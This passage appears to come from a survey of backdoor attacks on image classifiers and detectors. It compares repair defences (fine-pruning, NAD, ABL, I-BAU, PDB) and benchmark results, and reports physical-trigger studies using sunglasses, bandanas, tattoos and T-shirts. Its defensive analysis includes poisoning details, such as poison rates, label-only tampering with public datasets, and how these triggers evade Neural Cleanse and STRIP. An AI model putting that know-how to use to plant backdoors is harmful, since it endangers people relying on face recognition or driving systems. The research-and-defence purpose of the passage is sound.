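For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.001 per cent, or one in 100,000. None of these papers tested enough clean pictures to measure a rate that low. To be reasonably sure of it, a defender would need to test about 300,000 clean pictures with no false alarms. Gao and colleagues used 2,000.

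Gao and colleagues' method of setting the threshold also fails at such low rates. On CIFAR-10, the point on the bell curve with only 0.001 per cent below it is less than zero. Entropy is never negative, so a threshold set there would flag nothing. They had the same problem on MNIST at a rate of 0.05 per cent. The actual scores on CIFAR-10 were more encouraging, because the lowest clean score was 0.029 and the highest triggered score was almost exactly zero. A threshold between the two might produce very few false alarms, but 2,000 pictures are too few to show whether the rate would be as low as one in 100,000.

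Requiring two different checks to agree would reduce false positives. If each had a 5 per cent false positive rate and their mistakes were independent, they would both flag only 0.25 per cent of clean inputs, or 2,500 in a million, and still catch about nine of the ten triggered ones. In practice, both checks would probably wrongly flag the same unusual pictures, so the combined false positive rate would be higher.

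Video lets a detector check the same object repeatedly. Chou and colleagues filmed a banana with and without a printed adversarial patch. SentiNet made mistakes on 6 to 10 per cent of single frames, but a majority vote over every ten frames was always correct. The test used only one object and one patch, and voting would not help if the same mistake recurred in most frames, as may well happen with an odd-looking sign.

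### What to do with a flagged input

A website that accepts uploads can reject a flagged picture or hold it for review. Reviewing 50,000 pictures at 3.3 seconds each, the speed of the students in the *Hide and Seek* study, would take about 46 hours. Review is easier at a building with face recognition at the door, because a guard can check the identity card of anyone the system flags.

Rejecting a flagged input is more dangerous in a car. If the car ignores a flagged stop sign, it may drive on, which is what the attacker wanted. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe designed Februus for such cases, where the system has to act on every input. But repairing every input lowers accuracy on clean traffic signs, causing about 16,500 extra mistakes per million signs to prevent ten attacks. A mistake chosen by an attacker may do more harm than an ordinary one, but probably not enough to justify so many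 extra mistakes when attacks are so rare.

One compromise would be to repair only the inputs that another check has flagged. If flagged signs were otherwise like the rest, repairing 50,000 of them would add about 800 mistakes, compared with 16,500 from repairing every sign. None of these papers tested that combination.

Flagged inputs can also help show whether the model has a backdoor. A single alarm is weak evidence when nearly all alarms are false, but several flagged pictures with the same yellow square and the same predicted label would be a strong reason to stop using the model. The defender should save flagged inputs and group them by predicted label, because triggered pictures for one backdoor usually share a label, while false alarms may be spread over many. With ten confirmed triggered pictures, the defender would have as many as Cheng and colleagues used to build a BEAGLE scanner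 for other models.

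## Removing backdoors, and how defences compare in side-by-side tests

A defender who finds or suspects a backdoor can throw the model away, but training a replacement may take days, and someone who downloaded the model may not have the data. Repairing the model usually takes less time and data. Most repair methods train the model a little further on a small set of clean pictures. Other methods are used during the original training and are meant to produce a clean model from poisoned data.

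### Pruning silent neurons

The BadNets road-sign network had neurons near its end that were active only when the trigger was present. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, reasoned that a defender could remove such neurons without knowing the trigger, because they stay silent on clean pictures. Their method has two steps:

1. Run the model on clean pictures and record the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer (the last layer of pattern filters). Delete neurons, starting with the quietest, until clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
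2. Fine-tune what is left, which means training it briefly on the clean pictures.

Fine-tuning alone often fails because it changes a neuron's weights only if some training picture activates the neuron, so a backdoor in inactive neurons survives. Pruning alone fails if a dishonest trainer makes clean and triggered pictures activate the same neurons. In one face recognition model trained this way, the backdoor survived until pruning had cut accuracy on clean pictures to below 23 per cent. Fine-tuning can change these shared neurons, however, because clean pictures activate them.

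The table gives attack success rates for models whose trainer did not anticipate pruning.

| Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses pasted on faces | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise added to spoken digits | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Post-it note on road signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The road-sign figures are high partly because any wrong answer counted as a success for that attack. Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points in these tests, and accuracy rose on road signs. Fine-tuning the networks took only a few minutes on data-centre processors.

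The loss of accuracy depends heavily on how much clean data the defender has. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied fine-pruning to models with no backdoor. Accuracy fell by 3.79 points when the defender had 1 per cent of the training data and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it.

### Distilling from a fine-tuned copy

Fine-pruning did much worse in *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), where it left the attack success rate at 99.7 per cent on a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets patch. The researchers suspect that the last convolutional layer of their small network had too few neurons to keep the backdoor separate from ordinary recognition.

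In their own method, NAD, the defender first fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean pictures. This copy, the "teacher", then stays fixed while the defender trains the original model, the "student", to label the same pictures correctly and to respond to the same parts of each picture as the teacher.

To compare the two, NAD computes an attention map at several layers. The map adds up the squared outputs of all the layer's filters at each position in the picture. The student's loss on one picture is

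loss = L(F(x), y) + β Σ ‖ T/‖T‖ − S/‖S‖ ‖

where T and S are the teacher's and student's maps, the sum runs over the layers, and the double bars mean the length of a vector. Dividing each map by its length removes differences in overall strength, so only the pattern matters. β sets how much the match counts compared with correct labels.

With 5 per cent of the training data, NAD cut the patch's success rate from 100 to 4.8 per cent, while fine-tuning alone cut it only to 17.2 per cent, so the student seems to have a weaker backdoor than its teacher. Clean accuracy fell from 85.7 to 81.2 per cent, about as much as with fine-tuning. However, the researchers chose a different β for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot do.

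### Unlearning what the model learned too fast

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), from largely the same team, needs no clean data but requires control of the training run. Models tend to learn triggers early, so poisoned pictures tend to have a low loss. Deleting the pictures with the lowest loss does not work well, because some poisoned pictures still have a high loss, and certain attacks succeed even if only 50 or 100 poisoned pictures remain. ABL therefore uses the suspicious pictures to weaken the backdoor instead of relying on finding every poisoned one.

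In the first stage, the algorithm tries to stop the loss on any picture from staying below 0.5. If it drops to 0.3, the next training step pushes it back up. Poisoned pictures are so easy to learn that their loss falls below the limit anyway. The algorithm then sets aside the 1 per cent of pictures with the lowest loss. In the second stage, it minimises

average loss on the remaining pictures − average loss on the isolated pictures

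Because of the minus sign, training pushes the model to get the isolated pictures wrong. If 5,000 pictures in a dataset of 50,000 are poisoned, the algorithm isolates only 500, so the model still learns the backdoor from at least 4,500 poisoned pictures. But the poisoned pictures share a trigger and a target label, so unlearning the link between the two on a few hundred pictures can break it for the rest. Li and colleagues found that isolating 1 per cent of the data was enough even when half of it was poisoned. They reported almost the same clean accuracy as training on clean data, though later tests found much larger losses.

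### Unlearning a worst-case trigger

I-BAU, by Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, repairs a finished model with a small clean set. It looks for the weights that solve

min over weights of [ max over δ of the average of L(F(x + δ), y) ]

Here δ is one pattern, limited in size, that the algorithm adds to every clean picture x. The inner search finds the pattern that causes the most errors. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model gives the correct label y despite the pattern. The two steps repeat because changing the weights also changes which pattern is worst. The "implicit hypergradient" in the title is a way to account for that dependence when adjusting the weights.

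Unlike Neural Cleanse, I-BAU does not have to search for each target label separately. In a comparison in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025), I-BAU reduced the success rate of a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 from 88.9 to 1.8 per cent, and clean accuracy fell from 92.3 to 89.6 per cent. In the same comparison, fine-tuning reduced the success rate to 8.4 per cent without reducing clean accuracy.

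### Planting a defensive trigger

*Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor* (Wei, Zha and Wu, 2024) presents PDB, a method in which the defender adds a second backdoor strong enough to override the attacker's. PDB does not try to find the attacker's trigger. It requires control of training and a small set of clean data.

The defender puts a defensive trigger on each clean picture and shifts its label by one, so that a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. The model trains on these pictures together with the suspect dataset. When the model is in use, the system adds the defensive trigger to every input and shifts the model's answer back by one, so that a 4 becomes a 3.

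If the input also carries the attacker's patch, the two triggers compete. To strengthen the defensive trigger, the defender can make it larger, give its training examples more weight, or train on varied copies of them. The defensive trigger can also use pixel values outside the range of an ordinary image, so an attacker cannot reproduce it in an image file or on a real object. But the attacker's backdoor stays in the model, so anyone who runs the model without the defensive trigger is still exposed. This makes PDB a poor choice for a developer who plans to publish the weights.

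### What a repair costs a clean model

Researchers usually measure how much accuracy a backdoored model loses when it is repaired. A defender who repairs every downloaded model as a precaution will mostly be repairing clean ones, so the accuracy lost by clean models matters more. Xu and colleagues measured both losses on CIFAR-10. They trained models on data with a BadNets patch in 10 per cent of the pictures, and matching models on data with no more than ten poisoned pictures, too few to plant the backdoor. The table shows the average loss of clean accuracy, in percentage points, over eleven pairs.

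| Defence | Clean pictures needed | Loss, backdoored model | Loss, model without a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A small set | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Fine-pruning | A small set | −0.22 (a gain) | 1.05 |
| NAD | A small set | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| I-BAU | A small set | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| ABL | None | 9.4 | 33.2 |

All five defences brought the patch's success rate to 5 per cent or less in every run. If one downloaded model in a hundred had a backdoor, the average loss per model would be about 5.7 points with I-BAU and about 0.14 with fine-tuning.

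ABL ruined most of the models that had no backdoor, probably because it always isolates some pictures. If none are poisoned, it isolates easy clean ones and trains the model to get them wrong.

Average accuracy can also hide large losses in a few classes. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, compared the accuracy of each class before and after repair, using 5 per cent of the training data. The table shows their results for a patch on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

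| Defence | Attack success after repair | Change in average accuracy | Largest loss in one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.8% | −0.6 points | 13.7 points |
| Fine-pruning | 3.7% | −0.6 points | 16.0 points |
| NAD | 0.9% | −9.0 points | 30.3 points |
| I-BAU | 0.8% | −4.6 points | 29.0 points |

CIFAR-100 has only 100 test pictures per class, so chance probably accounts for part of the largest losses. But I-BAU had a similar result on German traffic signs, where accuracy fell by 1.0 point on average and by 29.4 points in the worst class. If that class were the stop sign, the repair could do more harm than a backdoor that nobody used. A defender with enough labelled pictures should therefore check each class separately.

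### The 2025 comparison

Researchers usually test a new defence in their own set-up, which makes published scores hard to compare. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers and then ran more than 3,000 experiments. Their review found that researchers relied heavily on MNIST and CIFAR-10, considered an attacker who knows the defence for about 58 per cent of defences, and reported run time for roughly 5 per cent. Only nine papers measured how noticeable the triggers were.

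The experiments covered 16 defences, three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and the 1,000-class ImageNet) and four network designs, including one vision transformer. Poison rates ranged from 0.5 to 20 per cent, and some runs used clean data. The five attacks were a BadNets patch, a faint overlay, slight warping, a computed noise pattern, and Narcissus, a clean-label method.

Some defences removed the plain-patch backdoor almost completely, while others barely weakened it. Without a defence, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-100 was between 97 and 99 per cent, depending on the network. NAD and PDB reduced it to 1 per cent or less, with clean accuracy between 60 and 70 per cent. Incompatibility Clustering, which filters the data before training, left it at 93.8 per cent. On MNIST, NAD and PDB left success rates of roughly 10 to 18 per cent. A rate of 10 per cent may mean that the backdoor was completely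 removed, since a clean model can also score 10 per cent on ten classes.

Abad and colleagues also repeated the patch test ten times on one network with a poison rate of 0.5 per cent. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. A single successful removal is therefore weak evidence that the defence will work again.

The other triggers were generally harder to remove on CIFAR-100, although the type of trigger made little difference on MNIST. Narcissus was the hardest to remove. Two defences suppressed it but reduced clean accuracy to single digits. Trap and Replace was more usable, with 22 per cent attack success and 53 per cent clean accuracy. Neural Cleanse and two newer model scans also missed successful Narcissus backdoors, although they detected successful patch backdoors across different networks.

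### The collapse on ImageNet

Most of the defences failed on ImageNet. The table gives averages across attacks and network designs. Undefended models trained on clean data averaged about 69 per cent accuracy.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, 1% poison | Attack success, 1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 70.9% | 70.8% | 0.2% |
| BadExpert | 78.7% | 76.8% | 57.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 0.1% | 16.0% | 84.6% |
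| I-BAU | 1.2% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| ABL | 69.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| NAD | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% |

With 1,000 classes, random guessing is right 0.1 per cent of the time, so NAD and ABL left the model useless at this poison rate. The low attack success rates for ABL and I-BAU don't count as successes, because those models could no longer recognise anything, including the trigger. BadExpert, an input check, preserved accuracy but missed many triggered pictures.

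Only Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of a poisoned dataset before training, worked on ImageNet. It did badly on the smaller dataset, CIFAR-100, where clean accuracy was 12.6 per cent even without any poison, and the attacks still succeeded 68.3 per cent of the time at a poison rate of 20 per cent. A developer could not have predicted from the CIFAR-100 results which defence would work on ImageNet.

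Several defences also lowered the accuracy of clean CIFAR-100 models. Undefended networks averaged 79.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.6 after PDB, 68.3 after NAD and 39.6 after I-BAU. ABL left the average unchanged at 79.9 per cent, but Xu and colleagues measured a 33-point loss with it on CIFAR-10. The two studies used different datasets and networks, so it is unclear how often ABL causes such a large loss in clean models. The averages can also exclude failed runs.

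### Computing time

The 2,798 successful runs in the main comparison took more than 170 days of computing time. PDB, Incompatibility Clustering and AIBD did not finish within the ten-hour limit in some settings. Some ImageNet runs timed out even after 24 hours, and others failed because they needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

A ten-hour limit disadvantages a method such as PDB, which works during training, because training an ordinary model can itself take days. It is fairer to compare the method's running time with the time needed to train the same model without a defence, and Abad and colleagues recommend that papers report this. Repairing a finished model should usually take much less time. Liu and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned AlexNet within an hour, while training it from scratch can take more than six days.

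### How far the results can be trusted

Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code, and they acknowledge that this probably made several look worse than they are. For example, a learning rate that suits very small images may destroy an ImageNet model's accuracy. A competent developer would notice that accuracy had fallen to 0.1 per cent and try other settings, so the ImageNet results overstate how badly these methods would perform with careful tuning.

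Tuning is limited, though, because the developer can measure clean accuracy after each attempt but cannot measure the attack success rate without the trigger. The settings that best preserve accuracy may barely change the model and leave the backdoor in place. Tests at default settings are therefore a reasonable guide to what a defender can expect from a method without extra information.

The experiments also tested only 16 of the many published defences, and only on image classifiers. The review drew almost entirely on nine leading conferences, so it could have missed good methods published elsewhere. Two of the five attacks, the noise pattern and Narcissus, had almost no effect on undefended ImageNet models, so the ImageNet results mainly concern the patch, the overlay and the warping.

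### BackdoorBench and its scores

The main alternative is *BackdoorBench* (2024), a shared code library with a public leaderboard. Its expanded version includes 20 attacks and 32 defences, with results for 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence. (Abad and colleagues describe it as covering only 12 defences.) It offers more methods than the 2025 study, but that study uses a harder dataset. BackdoorBench's leaderboard uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and German traffic signs, so it cannot show whether performance collapses on the full ImageNet. Its software also does not accept a poison rate of zero, which makes it difficult to measure harm to clean models.

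The benchmark combines the two results of a defence in one score, the defence effectiveness rating:

rating = ½ × [max(0, fall in attack success) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1]

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that reduces attack success from 100 to 5 per cent and lowers accuracy by 3 points scores ½ × (0.95 − 0.03 + 1), or 0.96. The formula overrates destructive methods. A defence that removed the backdoor completely but cut clean accuracy from 70 per cent to almost zero would score about 0.65, which is higher than the score for doing nothing. Readers therefore need to look at attack success and clean accuracy separately.

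Some of the accuracy results are also misleading because the models were undertrained. Xu and colleagues found that, for three of the 16 attacks they examined in BackdoorBench, training ended before the scheduled drop in the learning rate. Almost any fine-tuning improved the resulting models, so defences appeared to remove the backdoor without reducing accuracy. Correcting the schedule turned these accuracy gains into losses on models that had never been poisoned. Of 48 defence papers they read in full, two relied on these cases to claim that a defence did not reduce accuracy.

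The BadNets patch was not one of the three attacks, so its published accuracy figures do not have this fault. But the training schedule also affected removal. When Xu and colleagues trained the patch models on the faulty schedule, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD cleared the backdoor in only 15 of 33 cases, compared with 33 of 33 under the normal schedule with the same trigger. A defender who downloads a model usually doesn't know which training schedule its publisher used.

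### Patches as the standard test

BadNets is one of the two attacks that researchers use most often to test defences. Its trigger is simple, well known and usually easy for a model to learn. The same few removal methods give very different results on BadNets patches in CIFAR-10, even though removal should be easiest here. The table lists the attack success rate that remained after repair.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD |
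|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2021 | 17.2% | 99.7% | 4.8% |
| *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* | 8.4% | Not listed | 4.9% |
| Song and colleagues | 3.0% | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| Xu and colleagues, using BackdoorBench | 1.5% | 5% or less | 1.4% |
| Xu and colleagues, using their own set-up | 37% | Not listed | 48% |

The last two rows come from the same paper but differ in network, poison rate and training details. None of these differences would be obvious to someone who had only the finished model.

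The results from Song and colleagues are also better than a real defender could count on. For each method, they saved the model at several stages of repair, kept the versions with an attack success rate of 10 per cent or less, and chose the most accurate. This is a fair way to study accuracy losses, as they set out to do, but a defender without the trigger cannot make this selection and might stop the repair too early.

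Good results on patches, the field's most common test, are also a poor guide to how well a defence works on other triggers. In the BackdoorBench tests by Xu and colleagues, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed the patch backdoor in all 33 cases but succeeded in only one of 69 cases with four other attacks, whose triggers included a faint overlay and a reflection.

Backdoors triggered by sunglasses in photographs of faces were also harder to remove than those triggered by patches. In *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense*, I-BAU lowered the attack success rate only from 86.2 to 82.9 per cent. NAD lowered it to 40.4 per cent, but clean accuracy fell from 93.3 to 70.4 per cent.

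A backdoor may return even after its measured success rate has fallen to near zero. Song and colleagues cite two studies in which repaired models still contained traces of the backdoor, and an attacker or further training could bring it back. A developer who fine-tunes a repaired model for a new task should therefore repeat any backdoor tests afterwards.

A defender who still has the training data can filter it and retrain, which avoids leftover traces of the backdoor if the filter catches enough of the poison. For a downloaded model, fine-tuning on trusted pictures is a reasonable precaution because it takes little computation and did little harm to clean models in these tests. It is not a good reason to use a model from a source the defender would otherwise reject. If a scan has recovered a likely trigger, the defender can paste it onto clean pictures before and after the repair, which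 at least shows whether the repair weakened the effect of that particular trigger.

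## Physical objects as triggers

To use a backdoor against a camera, an attacker needs a real object, and the BadNets experiments include one attempt. Gu and colleagues stuck a standard yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, photographed it, and gave the picture to their backdoored road-sign model. The model labelled it a speed limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. (They made sure that no cars were nearby and took the note down afterwards.)

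The model had learned its backdoor from signs with digitally pasted stickers, so the photograph is evidence that such a backdoor can respond to a real note. One photograph does not show how reliably it responds, because a model that misread half of all such pictures would have had an even chance of misreading this one. Gu and colleagues reported no tests at other distances, at other angles or in other light.

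### Seven objects on ten faces

Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, ran a much larger test on face recognition. They photographed 10 volunteers with and without seven ordinary objects: sunglasses, a bandana, coloured dot stickers, white tape, clip-on earrings and two temporary face tattoos, one outlined and one filled in. Of the 3,205 photographs, taken indoors and outdoors, 535 showed none of the objects.

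For each attack, they added pictures of volunteers wearing the same object to the training data and labelled every picture as one person. The backdoor worked if the model then identified anyone wearing the object as that person. They started from three networks already trained to recognise faces, retrained only the last layers, and repeated each attack with each volunteer as the target.

The table gives average attack success rates at a poison rate of 25 per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets. Models without a backdoor were 99 to 100 per cent accurate.

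| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% (100%) | 94% (99%) | 100% (100%) |
| Bandana | 98% (100%) | 98% (94%) | 99% (100%) |
| Coloured dots | 100% (98%) | 96% (90%) | 98% (90%) |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% (99%) | 95% (92%) | 99% (90%) |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% (99%) | 95% (93%) | 99% (90%) |
| White tape | 98% (98%) | 81% (94%) | 95% (97%) |
| Earrings | 69% (92%) | 85% (63%) | 58% (89%) |

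Every object except the earrings had an attack success rate above 90 per cent on all three networks, apart from white tape on DenseNet. The paper calls the effect on clean accuracy negligible, which is true for VGG16 and for sunglasses, but the dots and tattoos lowered it by 7 to 10 percentage points on the other two networks. A customer who knew that such models normally recognise almost everyone would have reason to suspect a problem.

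A smaller experiment suggests that the results are not limited to faces. Wenger and colleagues put a yellow smiley sticker on everyday things such as backpacks and mugs and trained a model to recognise nine kinds of object. At a poison rate of 10 per cent, attack success and clean accuracy both exceeded 90 per cent.

### Why the earrings failed

The tattoos are about the same size as the earrings, so size doesn't explain the difference. Heat maps showed that the networks relied mostly on the middle of the face, even when the person was wearing earrings. To test whether position was the cause, Wenger and colleagues edited the photographs to put the earring in the middle of the face. Its success rate on VGG16 rose from 69 to 99 per cent. When they moved the sunglasses and the bandana down to the neck, the sunglasses' success rate fell from 99 to 81 per cent and the bandana's from 98 to 72 per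 cent.

On DenseNet, objects off the face seem to work better, and sunglasses at the neck reached 100 per cent attack success. But clean accuracy was only 82 per cent for that model and 63 per cent for the one with earrings. Wenger and colleagues think that when a network cannot use the earrings, it links the target label to facial features in the poisoned pictures. It then gives that label to people who have similar features but are not wearing the trigger. Some of the apparent success is therefore general misclassification, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal.

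These networks had learned to focus on faces before they were retrained on images with earrings, and a network trained from scratch might also learn to use the edge of the picture. For systems like those in the study, though, the finding is useful to a defender, because asking people to uncover their faces at a door camera would remove most of the objects that worked.

### Poor pictures, partial control and pasted objects

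Moving a digital patch by two or three pixels can disable a backdoor, but photographs of people wearing an object already vary in position and angle. Wenger and colleagues blurred the test pictures, compressed them and added random noise. The sunglasses and the bandana still triggered the backdoor when this damage had clearly lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures. For some other objects, attack success and accuracy fell together. Defenders therefore can't rely on poor image quality to block the attack and leave recognition working. The researchers also filmed volunteers in a new setting, and the bandana worked on 95 per cent of the faces extracted from the video.

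In the main experiment, the attacker could add poisoned pictures of everyone in the dataset. A dishonest contributor to a larger dataset would have less control, so Wenger and colleagues tested that case by combining their 10 volunteers with 65 public figures from PubFig. The attacker could poison only a quarter of the volunteers' pictures, and the target was one of the public figures. The attack still succeeded 100 per cent of the time with sunglasses, 98 with the bandana, 97 and 99 with the tattoos, 85 with the dots and 68 with white tape. In a few more tests with up to 500 people, the success rates for sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95 per cent.

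An attacker may not need to photograph people wearing the trigger object. Wenger and colleagues trained models on pictures with digitally added sunglasses or bandanas, then tested them on people wearing real ones. The real objects triggered the backdoor about as well as the pasted ones. This agrees with the result from the stop sign photograph, and it means a defender worried only about real objects still has to filter the training data for pasted ones. Pasting may leave sharp edges that frequency analysis can detect, but the study didn't test that filter.

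### Hats and headbands set off the backdoor

If an attacker uses an ordinary object as the trigger, similar-looking objects can also activate the backdoor. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers in 26 common accessories, including masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery, and tested the backdoored models on the pictures. More than half of the accessories activated the bandana backdoor over 50 per cent of the time, and hats and headbands were among those that did so most often.

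The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The 26 accessories activated it about 20 per cent of the time on average, and of 15 other pairs of sunglasses, only one activated it at all. It was selective because three of the volunteers wore glasses in their clean pictures, which taught the model that glasses alone do not indicate the target. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained the model, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. Clarke and colleagues found the same effect with handwritten digits, where clean examples similar to the poisoned ones made the backdoor more precise.

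An attacker can reduce these accidents, but Wenger and colleagues could not eliminate them for the bandana. Although the paper does not propose it, a company could use this weakness to test a face recognition system before installing it, by photographing a few employees in hats, scarves and glasses and checking whether the system keeps misidentifying them as the same person. This test would very probably have exposed the backdoor in the study's bandana models, although the tester would not have known which object the attacker had chosen.

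### Four defences against six objects

Wenger and colleagues also tested four well-known defences on the six objects that worked as triggers. The table gives the share of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse flagged and, for the other three defences, the average share of poisoned pictures or triggered inputs that they caught.

| Object | Neural Cleanse | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | STRIP |
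|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dots | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

The Neural Cleanse figures are averages over ten target labels, so each 10 per cent probably represents one model. Neural Cleanse searches for a small, fixed pattern that changes the label of any picture. A bandana is large, folds differently each time and moves with the head, so no small pattern is a good substitute for it. The dots look most like a digital patch and were the easiest to find. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Neural Cleanse also missed every model with a tattoo as the trigger.

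Spectral signatures and activation clustering both assume that poisoned pictures cause different activity inside the model than clean ones. Wenger and colleagues tested this by comparing the model's neuron values on clean and triggered pictures. In the last fully connected layer, the correlation ranged from 0.33 for sunglasses to 0.74 for the filled-in tattoo, where 1 means an identical pattern. They suggest that a face recognition model already has features for things people wear, so a real object stands out less than a block of random pixels. That is plausible, but sunglasses were no easier to filter than the tattoos, despite having the lowest correlation.

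The high poison rate may be part of the reason. The training set had about 430 clean pictures, or 43 per person. A 25 per cent poison rate added about 143 poisoned pictures, all labelled as the target, so they outnumbered the clean pictures under that label by roughly three to one. Both filters are designed to flag an unusual minority, which in this case was the clean pictures. Activation clustering flagged 58 to 74 per cent of clean pictures, a higher share than of poisoned ones. All the defence tests used the same poison rate, so they cannot separate this explanation from the one about ordinary objects.

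Removing the pictures that spectral signatures had flagged hardly helped. When Wenger and colleagues trained new models without them, the attack success rate fell by less than 2 per cent.

STRIP's failure is easier to explain. STRIP blends the input with other pictures and checks whether the model keeps giving the same label. A bright digital square is still visible after blending, but a tattoo or a bandana fades into the other picture, so the labels vary much as they would for a clean input. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, STRIP caught only 11 per cent of inputs with the outline tattoo, which consists of thin lines. This explanation doesn't depend on the poison rate, so STRIP's failure is probably the most general of the defence results.

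### How practical the face attack is

The experiments support the claim that a trigger object can work reliably once an attacker has put enough poisoned pictures into the right dataset. That is narrower than the abstract's description of physical backdoors as "a serious real-world threat". Wenger and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need to control 15 to 25 per cent of the training data, which is hundreds of times the share of LAION-400M that someone could have controlled by buying $1,000 worth of expired domains.

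If 25 per cent of the pictures were poisoned, a random sample of ten would contain at least one poisoned picture 94 per cent of the time. The poisoned pictures would also have the wrong labels. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (2024) argues that, for this reason, human inspection could easily detect earlier physical attacks in general. In a dataset of ten colleagues, anybody who knew them would notice that most of the pictures under one name showed other people, though the same mistake would be harder to spot among 500 strangers.

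The partial-control test is closer to a real attack, because the poisoned pictures came from one contributor to a larger collection. But the same volunteers appeared in both the poisoned training pictures and the triggered test pictures. An intruder would usually be a stranger to the system, and the study didn't test whether a stranger wearing the bandana could pass as the target. The attack therefore looks most realistic for an insider, or for a contractor who supplies both the pictures and the labels for a fairly small system. Abbasi and colleagues similarly describe physical triggers as highly effective under many conditions but sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

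### Objects already in public photographs

Photographing volunteers takes a lot of work, which has held back research on physical triggers. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) looked for suitable pictures in two public collections, ImageNet and Open Images. They counted how often each pair of objects appears in the same photograph and picked out objects that often appear with many others, such as jeans, wheels, chairs, doormats and chain-link fences. They excluded people and body parts, which are so common that they would set off a backdoor by accident.

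These objects become triggers only if an attacker changes the labels on pictures that contain them, so despite the title, they are not natural backdoors in the usual sense. In the original data, a tiger behind a fence has the label "tiger", and the fence does no harm. Because the attacker changes only the labels, a hash of each image would still match. A dataset maintainer who wants to rule out this kind of tampering therefore has to protect the labels as well as the images.

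The backdoors were weaker than those on faces. With three trigger objects from Open Images, a poison rate of 20 per cent and ten classes, the models gave the target label to 68 per cent of pictures containing the trigger. Clean accuracy was 72 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for models without a backdoor. Jeans and chairs vary far more than one particular bandana, which may explain the lower success rate.

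The same four defences also did badly on six datasets drawn from both collections. Neural Cleanse identified the target label in 16 per cent of models. Activation clustering detected 9.7 per cent of the poisoned pictures and STRIP 4 per cent. Spectral signatures detected 65 per cent, but filtering and retraining lowered the attack success rate by only 4 per cent on average. As with the faces, poisoned pictures probably outnumbered clean ones under the target label.

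Counting which objects appear together could also help defenders. Wenger and colleagues (2022) suggest using this method before training to find misleading correlations in a dataset, including real natural backdoors.

### Searching for objects instead of pixels

That paper found only one defence, among the many published by 2022, that was explicitly designed for physical triggers. Raj, Pal and Arora point out in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2021) that earlier trigger searches look for small patches or for faint noise spread over the whole picture. A person could not easily wear either. Their method looks for real objects, such as sunglasses and hats, that make a suspect model misidentify people.

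The simplest version would paste every object from a collection onto clean faces, in several places and at several sizes, and record how the model's outputs changed. Raj and colleagues treat this as a naive starting point for their method, which they also extend to backdoors that need a combination of objects. Because the objects are real, a positive result is easy to confirm. If the search returns a red hat, the defender can put one on and stand in front of the camera. However, the collection has to contain something similar to the attacker's object, though the accessory tests suggest that a rough match would often be enough.

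### Object detectors

A face recognition model usually receives one cropped face, while an object detector has to find things anywhere in a scene. *DETOUR* (2026), which uses a mug as the trigger, explains that a detector's backdoor therefore has to respond wherever the mug appears in the picture, at any distance and from different sides. The paper reports that its backdoor does so reliably. However, most offices and kitchens contain several mugs, so the backdoor could activate often enough for the detector's owner to notice.

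Detectors can also fail in more ways than classifiers. *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that labelled a person "teddy bear" when a printed bull's-eye was next to them. The bull's-eye had no effect on other objects. The article gives no success rate, so this example, like the stop sign photograph, is only a demonstration.

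A backdoor can also make a detector miss an object completely. In *Dangerous Cloak* (2022), the trigger was a T-shirt bought from a market, and the detector stopped marking a person who was wearing it. The paper tested four detectors on 19 videos with about 11,800 frames, and found that the backdoor still worked despite movement, folds in the cloth, and changes in distance, angle and lighting. This is much better evidence than a single photograph, but far weaker than 11,800 separate pictures would be, because neighbouring frames of a video are so similar. The attacker supplied either the finished detector or a pretrained model that the victim then adapted. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) describes a dataset of the same size that uses hats as well as T-shirts.

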